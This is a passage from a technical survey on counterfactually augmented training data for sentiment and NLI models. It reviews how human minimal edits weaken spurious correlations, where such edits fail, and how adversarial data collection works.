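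One reviewer called the film *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". A worker reversed the opinion but kept the film and its genre, changing the description to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and putting "thriller-drama" in scare quotes. Other workers weakened the praise, so that "more and more intriguing" became "only slightly more intriguing", or changed the rating in the text from 3 stars to 8.

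Two workers who edited the same review mostly changed different words. On average, both had edited only 25.5% of the places that either had edited. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each edit is therefore one of many ways to change the label, and some of the words that a worker left alone probably express opinion too.

NLI needed more edits because it has three labels and two sentences. The researchers drew 2,500 SNLI pairs with balanced labels. In one task, workers kept the premise and edited the hypothesis twice, once for each other label. In a separate task, they kept the hypothesis and edited the premise in the same way, so each pair got four edits. For example, the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" contradicts "The man has no glasses". Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears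 glasses" made it entailed, and "The man wears bifocals" made it neutral. In another pair, a worker replaced "an elderly woman" with "an elderly person" in the premise, so "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" no longer followed.

Three other workers then checked each edited pair. The researchers accepted their verdict if it was unanimous and decided themselves if it wasn't. They kept an original only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. According to *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper that trains on these data, 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits remained. A few of the remaining labels are debatable. For example, a woman "reading something about scissors" is labeled as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", but she could be doing both.

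Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the collection cost $10,778.14 in total, or about 94 cents for each edit in the final data sets. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit an NLI sentence. The NLI edits took roughly four times as long as Bowman and Dahl's minimum for writing a new NLI example.

### Why untouched words lose their pull

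The third instruction, to change nothing unnecessarily, weakens the spurious correlations. Workers reverse every label but have no reason to delete "horror", so the word is as strongly associated with positive reviews in the edits as with negative reviews in the originals. The two associations cancel when a model trains on both sets, as they do when researchers test a model on a contrast set and its originals together.

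A word such as "great" behaves differently because workers do edit it. Suppose that "horror" occurs in 30 positive and 70 negative originals, and "great" in 70 positive and 30 negative ones. Suppose also that workers delete "great" whenever they make a review negative but keep it when they make one positive.

| Reviews containing the word | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
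| "horror", originals | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| "horror", edits | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| "horror", both | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| "great", originals | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| "great", edits | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| "great", both | 100 | 30 | 77% |

In reality the link would grow even stronger, since "great" was also among the words that workers most often added to negative reviews.

The correlation between "horror" and the label cancels exactly, however lopsided the original counts are. Nobody has to suspect the word beforehand, which is the method's main advantage over a list of banned words. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both sets together, "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted sentiment. Neither did odder words such as "jesus", "script" and "minutes", which had been among the strongest predictors in each set alone.

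Making a model rely more on the edited words can backfire, however. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found that sexism and hate speech detectors trained on edited data more often flagged harmless uses of gendered and identity terms.

The counts also don't guarantee that every model will ignore "horror". A model that could recognise edited reviews might treat the word as negative in originals and positive in edits. Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell originals from edits. BERT was right for 77.3% of the reviews, where guessing gives 50%, so edited reviews can often be detected. In NLI, it scored 64.8% on edited premises and 69.7% on edited hypotheses, close to the 66.7% that comes from always giving the more common answer. It is therefore essential to test review models on unedited text.

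### Sentiment results against controls of equal size

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the reviews. The table gives the results for two of them, BERT and a Bi-LSTM. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads a text in both directions and, unlike BERT, had not been trained on other text beforehand.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM on originals | Bi-LSTM on edits | BERT on originals | BERT on edits |
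|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edits | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than chance on edited ones, and training it on twice as many originals hardly helped. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT was pretrained on a lot of text in which the spurious patterns of film reviews don't hold.

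The high scores on edited reviews after training on edits are weaker evidence than they look, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. A model can do well partly by learning how these people edit. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), which applied the method to sentiment, sexism and hate speech, left edited examples out of all its test sets to avoid inflated scores. Edited examples are a fairer test for models trained on edits by other people or machines. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses human-edited examples as out-of-distribution data for models trained on machine-made edits.

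Text from other sources provides a better test. BERT trained on a mix of original and edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of reviews, all unedited. It scored 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews, and 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter messages. Across the five models and three sources, training with edits scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

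Those test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a model can score higher on them by favoring the more common label. In their follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the sets and compared four models. Models trained with edits now did better in all 12 comparisons, by between 1.7 and 10.2 points. The gain for BERT was 3.3 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Yelp and 10.2 on Twitter. The gain on Amazon for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses word counts, fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. The advantage of edited reviews looks real, but its size depends a good deal on the model and the test set.

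The 3,400 originals may not be the right control, because IMDb reviews come with star ratings, so additional originals cost almost nothing, while each edit took several minutes of paid work. On ordinary IMDb reviews, BERT scored 93.2% when trained on 19,000 originals and 88.5% when trained on the small set of originals and edits. Adding the edits to the 19,000 originals left the 93.2% unchanged and raised accuracy on edited reviews by 5.6 points. Kaushik and colleagues ran the Amazon, Yelp and Twitter tests only with the 3,400-review training sets, so they didn't establish whether the edits were a better use of money than thousands of nearly free reviews.

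### NLI results and the hypothesis-only test

The combined NLI training set consisted of about 8,300 pairs, with 1,670 originals and four edits of each. BERT's results were more mixed on NLI than on sentiment.

| BERT's training pairs | Original SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| Originals and edits (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
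| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Compared with the control of equal size, training with edits raised scores by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 on edited hypotheses, but lowered them by 4.3 on ordinary SNLI. BERT trained on the full SNLI training set, which is 60 times larger, still scored ten points lower on edited premises than BERT trained with edits, but it scored higher on edited hypotheses. The experiment didn't include NLI data from other sources, and later tests on such data were disappointing.

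Kaushik and colleagues also repeated the hypothesis-only test. A Bi-LSTM trained on all of SNLI labelled 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly. When trained on the combined set, it scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. About nine points of that 25-point fall come from the combined set being far smaller than SNLI, since training on 8,300 unedited pairs gave a score of 60.2%. The edits account for the other sixteen points.

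The design of the data explains most of this. Workers edited the premise once for each of the two other labels, so every original hypothesis appears three times, once with each label. The hypothesis alone therefore doesn't help predict the label of these pairs.

The same design explains why the classifier trained on all of SNLI was right on only 15.4% of the test pairs with edited premises. Each hypothesis appears in two of these pairs, with the two labels it did not have originally, and the classifier has to give the same answer both times. It is therefore wrong twice if it predicts the original label and right once otherwise. Its accuracy should be 15.5%, half its error rate on the original pairs. The low score follows almost entirely from this design, so it adds little to the evidence that SNLI's labels can be predicted from the hypotheses.

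Some signal remains in the combined set, since 44.0% is well above chance. Kaushik and colleagues attribute it mainly to the original pairs, because the score fell to 32.4% when they trained on the edits alone. But without the originals, each original hypothesis appears only with new labels, which should push a classifier away from the old cues. The signal more likely comes from the roughly 3,300 hypotheses that workers wrote, each of which appears with a single label. When workers turned an entailed or neutral hypothesis into a contradiction, the words they added most often included "no", which was already associated with contradiction in SNLI.

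### What complete edits do to a linear model

The counting argument can also be made mathematically with Joshi and He's linear model, which gave the robust and spurious features equal weight when it had only ordinary labels. They describe an edit as shifting an example's features and reversing its label. An ideal edit moves the robust features to the average position of the opposite class, a shift of $-2\mu_r$ for a positive example, and leaves the spurious features unchanged.

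In the earlier example with one feature of each sort and class means of $+1$ and $-1$, an original and its edit are

$$(x_r,\ x_s)\ \text{with label } y \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x_r - 2y,\ x_s)\ \text{with label } -y$$

Training uses equal numbers of both, so each covariance is the average of its value among the originals and its value among the edits:

| Quantity | Originals | Edits | Both together |
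|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of $x_r$ with the label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of $x_s$ with the label | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Covariance of $x_r$ with $x_s$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Variance of each feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The spurious feature hasn't moved but the label has reversed, which is why the signs in the middle rows differ. Least squares now has to solve

$$2w_r + 0\,w_s = 1, \qquad 0\,w_r + 2w_s = 0$$

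and the weights become $(1/2,\ 0)$ instead of $(1/3,\ 1/3)$, exactly those of the model that uses only the robust feature. A stronger spurious feature makes no difference to the weights, because its covariances with the label and with $x_r$ still cancel.

This result depends on the editors leaving the spurious feature unchanged. If they rewrote each example from scratch, that feature would change along with the label, the edits would be ordinary examples of the other class, and the weights would stay at $(1/3,\ 1/3)$. Keeping everything else fixed is hard in practice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, using a language model to make the edits, and notes that changing a relevant quality of an answer may inadvertently change irrelevant ones. It therefore adds pairs labelled as ties to train the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences.

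Edits can also be too small, because workers who change as little as possible may stop before a text is typical of its new class. If each edit moves the robust feature by 1.5 instead of 2, the same calculation gives the robust feature a weight of about 0.47 and the spurious feature about −0.06. The spurious weight is in the wrong direction but still much closer to zero than 1/3. Leaving some robust features unedited is a more serious problem.

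Least squares can be fit to the pooled data without information about which edit belongs to which original. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, 2020) also uses these pairings, adding a term to the training objective that encourages the model's output to change most steeply in the direction from an original to its edit. Models trained this way did better on out-of-distribution tests. *PairCFR* also trains on the pairs, using contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent examples with different labels differently.

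### Two causal readings of an edit

Edits remove the spurious correlation whether the label causes the text, as Joshi and He assume, or the text determines the label. Kaushik and colleagues describe what an editor does in each case.

In the causal reading, the text comes before the label, as when an annotator reads a review and judges it. A hidden common cause links the robust feature to the spurious one. For example, horror films might tend to have both low budgets and poor acting. An editor breaks this link by giving each text two versions of the robust feature, one that fits the original label and one that doesn't, while keeping the spurious feature the same. The spurious feature is then unrelated to the label, so using it doesn't improve a model's predictions, even if the model detects the robust feature imperfectly.

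In the anticausal reading, the reviewer's opinion (the label) comes first and shapes the review. The researchers choose the opposite opinion, and the editor rewrites the review as it would have been if only the opinion had differed, which also breaks the correlation between label and genre.

Both the causal and anticausal readings predict good results with edited data, so such results can't show which reading is right. Under the causal reading, edits should help less as models improve, but under the anticausal reading the benefit need not shrink, because the spurious feature normally remains useful as extra evidence about the label.

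### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

Under both readings, noise that makes the robust feature harder to perceive should also shift weight to the spurious one, as measurement error did in the earlier causal example. In that example, unlimited noise would reduce the robust weight to 0 and raise the spurious weight to 1/2. Noise on the spurious feature should have the opposite effect if the model already relies on that feature.

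Kaushik and colleagues used this to test whether the words that people edit behave like robust features. They marked the words that workers had changed in the 1,707 original reviews. They replaced a growing share of these words with random ones, trained a model on the result, and repeated this five times. They then did the same with the words that workers had left alone. The table shows accuracy with no words replaced and with all the words of one kind replaced. The SVM in the table is a linear classifier.

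| Model and test set | No noise | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, edited IMDb reviews | 51.8% | 17.1% | 74.3% |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| SVM, Twitter | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| BERT, Twitter | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
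| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM's results fit the prediction very well. On IMDb itself, it hardly mattered which words the researchers replaced. On Yelp, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by 28.4 points, while replacing the unedited words raised it by 1.5, even though unedited words make up most of a review. The 17.1% accuracy on edited reviews also makes sense, because that classifier had only the unedited words to learn from, and the edited reviews contain those same words with the opposite label.

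BERT's results fit less well, because replacing the unedited words lowered its accuracy on every source, though by less than replacing the edited words did. That may be because BERT relies on context, and a review made mostly of random words has little context. Replacing only 20% of the unedited words raised its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp by two or three points. But replacing 10% of the words picked out by an automatic method raised even its IMDb accuracy, from 87.4% to 93%, so the model trained without noise may have come from a poor training run.

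The NLI version used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label, not words that they had edited. Replacing all the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on one of MultiNLI's two test sets from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing all the other words lowered it only to 70.8%. However, the researchers had chosen pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and in many of these the highlighted words outnumbered the rest, so some of the difference could be due to more words being replaced.

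Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether people were necessary. They repeated the experiment with words selected by attention, the mechanism a neural network uses to weight the words it reads. The contrast largely disappeared. The SVM scored 75.9% on Yelp without the selected words and 74.4% without the others. They then tried four programs of the time that rewrite positive text as negative and vice versa. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained on originals and these automatic rewrites, compared with 80.0% with additional originals and 83.3% with human edits. Much of the work has since moved to large language models, as *COFFEQA* (2026) recounts, but the instructions have changed little. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a model to edit the premise minimally, keep the hypothesis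 unchanged and arrive at a given label.

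## When edited examples fail to help

Edited examples improved models trained on film reviews, but they did not bring the same gains in NLI when researchers tested the models on text from other sources. One reason is that edits are expensive, so each one has to teach a model more than the ordinary examples that the same money would buy. Another is that workers tend to make the same few kinds of edit, so a model can rely too much on the words they change and too little on the rest of the text.

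### Edited and ordinary NLI examples

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI examples with and without edits, then used MultiNLI to test how well the models handled new material. Adding the edits to the 1,700 original examples raised accuracy, but the resulting 8,300 examples did no better than 8,300 unedited SNLI examples. Kaushik and colleagues had found a 20-point gain on edited premises, but the same pool of workers had written both the test set and the training edits.

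The edits roughly doubled the number of different four-word sequences in the training set. Huang and colleagues suggest this added variety may be why the edits helped at all. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary set had 40% more of these sequences than the edited one and gave about the same accuracy.

On most of the stress tests, the two sets of equal size also gave similar results. The exception was the negation test, where the model did worse with the edits than with the 1,700 originals alone. The edits didn't stop the model from relying on word overlap either, since accuracy on HANS stayed below 3% with every training set.

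### The price of an edit

If edits are only as good as ordinary examples, they are worth buying only when they are cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, measured how much cheaper they need to be. They worked with BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions that each come with a passage containing the answer, and expanded it as follows:

1. A worker saw a passage, a question and its correct answer, and changed the question so that the answer flipped, adding or removing at most four words.
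2. The worker kept trying until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, though it didn't have to get the question wrong.
3. Three workers answered each new question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred". The researchers dropped questions on which they disagreed or which the passage didn't answer.
4. Annotators answered the remaining questions again, this time without seeing the other versions, and the researchers dropped any that still caused disagreement.

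This produced 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, each with one original and its edits. Suppose that a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs $r$. A group of $c$ questions then costs $1+(c-1)r$, so a budget $b$ buys

$$C = \frac{b}{1+(c-1)r}$$

groups. A budget of 1,500 buys 1,500 new questions, or the following numbers of questions in groups of four:

| Price of an edit ($r$) | Groups | Questions |
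|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | about 536 | about 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

On a fixed budget, RoBERTa learned about equally well from edited and new questions when both cost the same. Edited sets were better when an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question ($r \le 0.6$). At a ratio of one third, Khashabi and colleagues put the advantage at about 10% on BoolQ's contrast set and 5% on questions from another data set, MultiRC. These test sets had only 339 and 260 questions, so 5% of the MultiRC set is 13 questions.

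The estimate that an edited question costs a third as much as a new one is partly a guess. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but they didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost and assumed a typical price of $0.60. They also assumed that someone has to write each new question. Where labelled examples already exist, as with star-rated film reviews, editing one costs far more than using another.

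They also trained RoBERTa separately on all of BoolQ's roughly 9,400 training questions and on about 9,700 questions from the edited collection, which allows a comparison at nearly equal size.

| Training questions | MultiRC | BoolQ | Crowd workers' edits | Experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3% | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| Edited collection | 76.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| Both | 78.8% | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% |

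Training on the collection edited by crowd workers improved results on MultiRC, but worsened them on BoolQ and didn't help with edits made by experts. The workers had used RoBERTa's confidence as a guide, so some of the gain on MultiRC may come from harder questions rather than from editing.

Editing doesn't seem to save time for NLI. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had professional annotators write three hypotheses for each premise. Under two of the five protocols, the annotators started from existing text, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence, instead of an empty box. They took three to four minutes per premise either way. A hypothesis is one short sentence, so there is little typing to save. Kaushik and colleagues' workers were slower still, taking about four minutes for a single NLI edit.

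### What happens to features that nobody edits

Joshi and He used their linear model to explain why edits can even do harm. Editing removes the correlation between the label and every word left unchanged, including words that the model should use. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children are eating" follows from it. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all editors change the verb, the number occurs equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does in edited reviews, and the model learns to ignore numbers, although they matter.

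The earlier example with complete edits had one robust and one spurious feature, each with class means of $+1$ and $-1$. This example splits the robust feature into two. Editors change the first, which has means of $\pm 0.5$, but not the second, which has means of about $\pm 0.866$. The squares of 0.5 and 0.866 add up to 1, so together the two are as informative as the single robust feature was.

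The unedited robust feature has a covariance of 0.866 with the label in the original examples and −0.866 in the edited ones, because editing reverses the label but leaves this feature unchanged. The average is zero, as it is for the spurious feature, and both features get a weight of zero. Least squares then reduces to $1.25\,w_1 = 0.5$ for the edited feature, which gives it a weight of 0.4.

| Model | Weights (edited robust, unedited robust, spurious) | Accuracy, same relation as in training | Accuracy, spurious feature is noise | Accuracy, spurious relation reverses |
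|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without edits | (0.17, 0.29, 0.33) | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained with incomplete edits | (0.40, 0, 0) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Robust features only | (0.25, 0.43, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Incomplete edits still help the model if the spurious relation reverses, but they hurt it if the spurious feature merely becomes uninformative.

Joshi and He measure the damage as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the model that uses only robust features, on test data where the spurious feature is noise. Let $m$ be the squared mean of the edited feature, here 0.25. The errors are

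$$\text{with edits: } \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)} = 0.30, \qquad \text{without edits: } \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

The edits therefore do harm whenever $m$ is below 0.5, that is, when editors change less than half of the robust signal. Joshi and He's paper gives a threshold of 0.767, but the proof in its appendix omits from one term the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which arises because both follow the label. Including this correlation lowers the threshold to 0.5. The two models are also equally accurate at $m = 0.5$ when the spurious feature is noise. The paper's argument still holds, but edits need to change less of the robust signal than it suggests.

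### Training on one type of edit

Real workers don't all make the same change, so Joshi and He tested how far the problem occurs in practice. They used rules to sort Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six types:

- replacing a word ("swimming" with "running")
- replacing a phrase ("saw" with "had just met")
- inserting words
- deleting words
- changing a quantity
- changing a negation

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The columns below show accuracy on each type of edit.

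| Training set | Word | Phrase | Insertion | Deletion | Quantity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 75.3% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped with edits of the same type but mostly hurt performance on other types. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others. The largest loss, 14 points on negation after training on insertions, was measured on only 80 examples, but there were also losses on larger test sets.

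The results on BoolQ were less discouraging. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, by between 2 and 12 points. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by two or three points. Because most of the training questions were ordinary ones, the model could still learn from features the editors had not changed.

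### Larger data sets and better models

A full set of edits contains many types, but Joshi and He found that its advantage still disappears as the data grow. Training with edits gave better results on MultiNLI than training on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. On BoolQ, the two did about equally well at 1,000 examples, and adding more edits lowered the score on MultiRC. New ordinary examples keep adding new robust features, but new edits seem to repeat the old types.

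The effect of the edits also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model can already learn rare robust features from ordinary examples. The results also fit the causal interpretation of edits, under which edits should help less as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

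Tests from 2026 don't settle whether edits help newer models. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, added one human-edited example for each original training example, which raised accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews from 77.9% to 92.7%. On ordinary SNLI pairs, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.4% with edited hypotheses, but only to 42.3% with edited premises. Guessing would give 33% on SNLI, so the baseline model had barely learned the task. Adding as many ordinary examples might have helped as much as adding edits, but the experiment didn't test this.

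Other recent work uses edits by language models. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, the best edits raised accuracy by 11.8 points on edited test pairs but only 1.2 points on ordinary ones. *Macro* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible gain on two classification data sets, and that one kind of machine edit lowered accuracy on both. *COFFEQA* notes that few researchers have fine-tuned large language models on edited data. None of these 2026 experiments compares human edits with an equal number of ordinary examples, so the older RoBERTa results remain the better evidence.

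### Shortcuts that edits strengthen

Editing cancels a spurious correlation only for words that the editors leave alone, and they often add "not". Joshi and He found that the edited NLI data tied negation in the hypothesis even more closely to contradiction than the original data did. On the negation stress test, the model trained with edits scored 49.6%, while the model trained on ordinary examples scored 57.5%. The gap was about the same (55.7% against 63.3%) on natural MultiNLI sentences with a negated hypothesis that didn't contradict the premise, so the odd wording of the stress test doesn't explain the result.

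The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. The share of entailments rose among examples in which the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. Edits made by language models show a similar pattern with negation. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* found that Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 often edit a text by just adding "not", which frequently fails to produce the intended label.

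In sexism and hate speech detection, the words at risk are those that name a group. An edit that replaces "women" and so makes a sexist message harmless shows that the word was necessary there. It doesn't show that the word is sufficient, but a model can easily learn to treat it that way. Sen and colleagues tested for this with tweets that mention gender or identity, and with HateCheck, a set of short test cases, many of which use identity terms harmlessly. For hate speech, edits made up about half of the training data. For sexism they made up a quarter, and all of them were harmless versions of sexist messages. These are the results for BERT:

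| Task and test set | Harmless texts flagged, ordinary training | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Harmful texts missed, ordinary training | Harmful texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the model trained with edits caught more harmful texts but also flagged more harmless ones. Part of this may come from a general tendency to flag more texts, which a moderator could also get by lowering the ordinary model's threshold. Even so, the posts a platform wrongly removes may come from people reporting abuse.

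The last row is a clear improvement. The model trained with edits correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the ordinary model had flagged. The type of edit seems to matter. On HateCheck, models trained on edits that changed only gender or identity words wrongly flagged harmless texts most often. For hate speech, mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced these errors without lowering the overall score.

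### Edits that depend on a guess

Editors can also leave a bias in place if they misunderstand how a text was produced. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product is irrelevant to this task, so editors reverse the opinion and keep the label.

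In an example from Mouli and colleagues, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group likes the product. Straightforward reviewers write positively if they like it and negatively if they don't. Sarcastic reviewers write positively if they dislike it and neutrally if they like it. An editor who sees a positive review assumes a straightforward author and writes a negative version, which is the right guess nine times out of ten. But an editor who always assumes this never writes the neutral version that a sarcastic author would have produced, so no edited example teaches the model to treat neutral and positive reviews alike. Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely context do not, in general, make a model ignore the spurious feature. They didn't measure how often real editors make this mistake.

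An edit also fails if it leaves the label correlated with the confounder. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with images of digits whose colours depend on the digit. Combining patches from several images makes new images, but each patch keeps its old combination of shape and colour, so the correlation remains. Breaking it requires varying the shape independently of the colours. The same problem would arise in text if an editor made a hostile review of a horror film favourable by turning the film into a comedy, because genre and sentiment would stay correlated.

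### Changing how people edit

The best-supported remedy is to collect more types of edit. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added types one at a time, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. A project could assign types, asking one worker to change a quantity and another to delete a phrase, and count the types as the edits come in. However, Joshi and He sorted existing edits by type, so their experiment doesn't show how well workers make the types of edit they are assigned.

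Constraints like these also slow annotators down. One of Bowman and colleagues' protocols required a hypothesis to be true or false of one premise but not of a similar second one. Annotators skipped about 10% of these prompts and wrote two sentences in the time that three took under the other protocols. A less restrictive approach is to give editors ideas. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) found that text retrieved from a related collection can encourage people to make more varied edits. Mouli and colleagues similarly recommend suggesting possible contexts to editors, such as a sarcastic author.

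The starting text may also matter. When Bowman and colleagues' annotators edited a copy of the premise, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. All the annotators received regular feedback that discouraged fixed patterns, but those who started with an empty text box still produced the usual associations. The comparison is imperfect because many annotators worked on several protocols in turn and had received more feedback by the later ones.

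Huang and colleagues propose having experts guide the workers toward known shortcuts. This is reasonable because expert edits work well as tests, but there is little evidence on how well they work as training data. In Sen and colleagues' study, experts wrote the hate speech edits and crowd workers wrote the sexism edits. The expert edits produced the only clear reduction in false alarms, on HateCheck, but they increased false alarms on tweets. Since expert time is scarce, it would be sensible to have experts check an early batch of edits for overused words before paying for the rest.

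Capping the share of edits limits the damage if they are too uniform. Joshi and He repeated their NLI experiment with 7,000 training examples, of which 700 were edits of a single type. The largest loss on any type of edit was 1.5 points, compared with 14 when edits made up half of a much smaller set. Accuracy across all types rose slightly, from 71.4% to about 73%, but this was measured on edited test examples, not on MultiNLI. A project could start with about 10% edits and add more only while accuracy keeps rising on unedited text from another source and doesn't fall on a negation test.

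## Asking people to write examples that fool a model

People who edit a text usually don't know which shortcuts a model has learned. Adversarial data collection gives them some idea by showing them a live model's answer to each new example they submit. They earn a bonus if the answer is wrong, which directs their effort to the model's current weaknesses but also gives them a reason to avoid whatever the model does well. In a large randomized experiment, the method improved performance on tests written to fool models but usually reduced it on other tests.

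### One round of collection

The NLI collection *Adversarial NLI* shows how a round works:

1. The researchers train a model on existing data. For the first round they trained BERT-large on SNLI and MultiNLI.
2. A worker receives a passage of a few sentences, which serves as the premise, and a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis that should have this label.
3. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label. If it predicts the target label, the worker can try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later ones.
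4. If it predicts another label, the worker notes why it may have gone wrong, and two other people check the target label. A third settles disagreements. The worker earns the bonus only if the label survives the check.
5. The researchers add the new pairs to the training data, including those that the model got right, and train a new model. They build the test set from confirmed errors only.

The check matters because the easiest way for a writer to make a model "wrong" is to give an example the wrong label. The model disagreed with the writers on 18.5% of all pairs, but confirmed errors made up only 9.5%. Writers took 4.7 minutes on average to produce each confirmed error, slightly more than the four minutes workers needed for an NLI edit.

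In question answering, researchers also have to define an error, because an answer can be partly right. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used the F1 score, which measures how far the model's answer and the worker's overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the worker's answer, and $R$ is the share of the worker's words that are in the model's. The model wins if the score is above 40%. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and the score is 80%, so the worker has to try again. But if the worker highlights one word and the model gives a five-word phrase that contains it, the score is 33% and the worker wins. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be disagreements about how long an answer should be.

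### Why fooling a model can correct the data or distort it

Suppose 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them are negative, and a model has learned to label every review containing that word as negative. Among reviews that contain "horror", only positive ones can fool the model, and writers who notice this will write more of them.

| Reviews containing "horror" | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
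|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 40 new reviews that fool the model | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Original data and the 40 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Original data and 200 such reviews | 230 | 70 | 77% |

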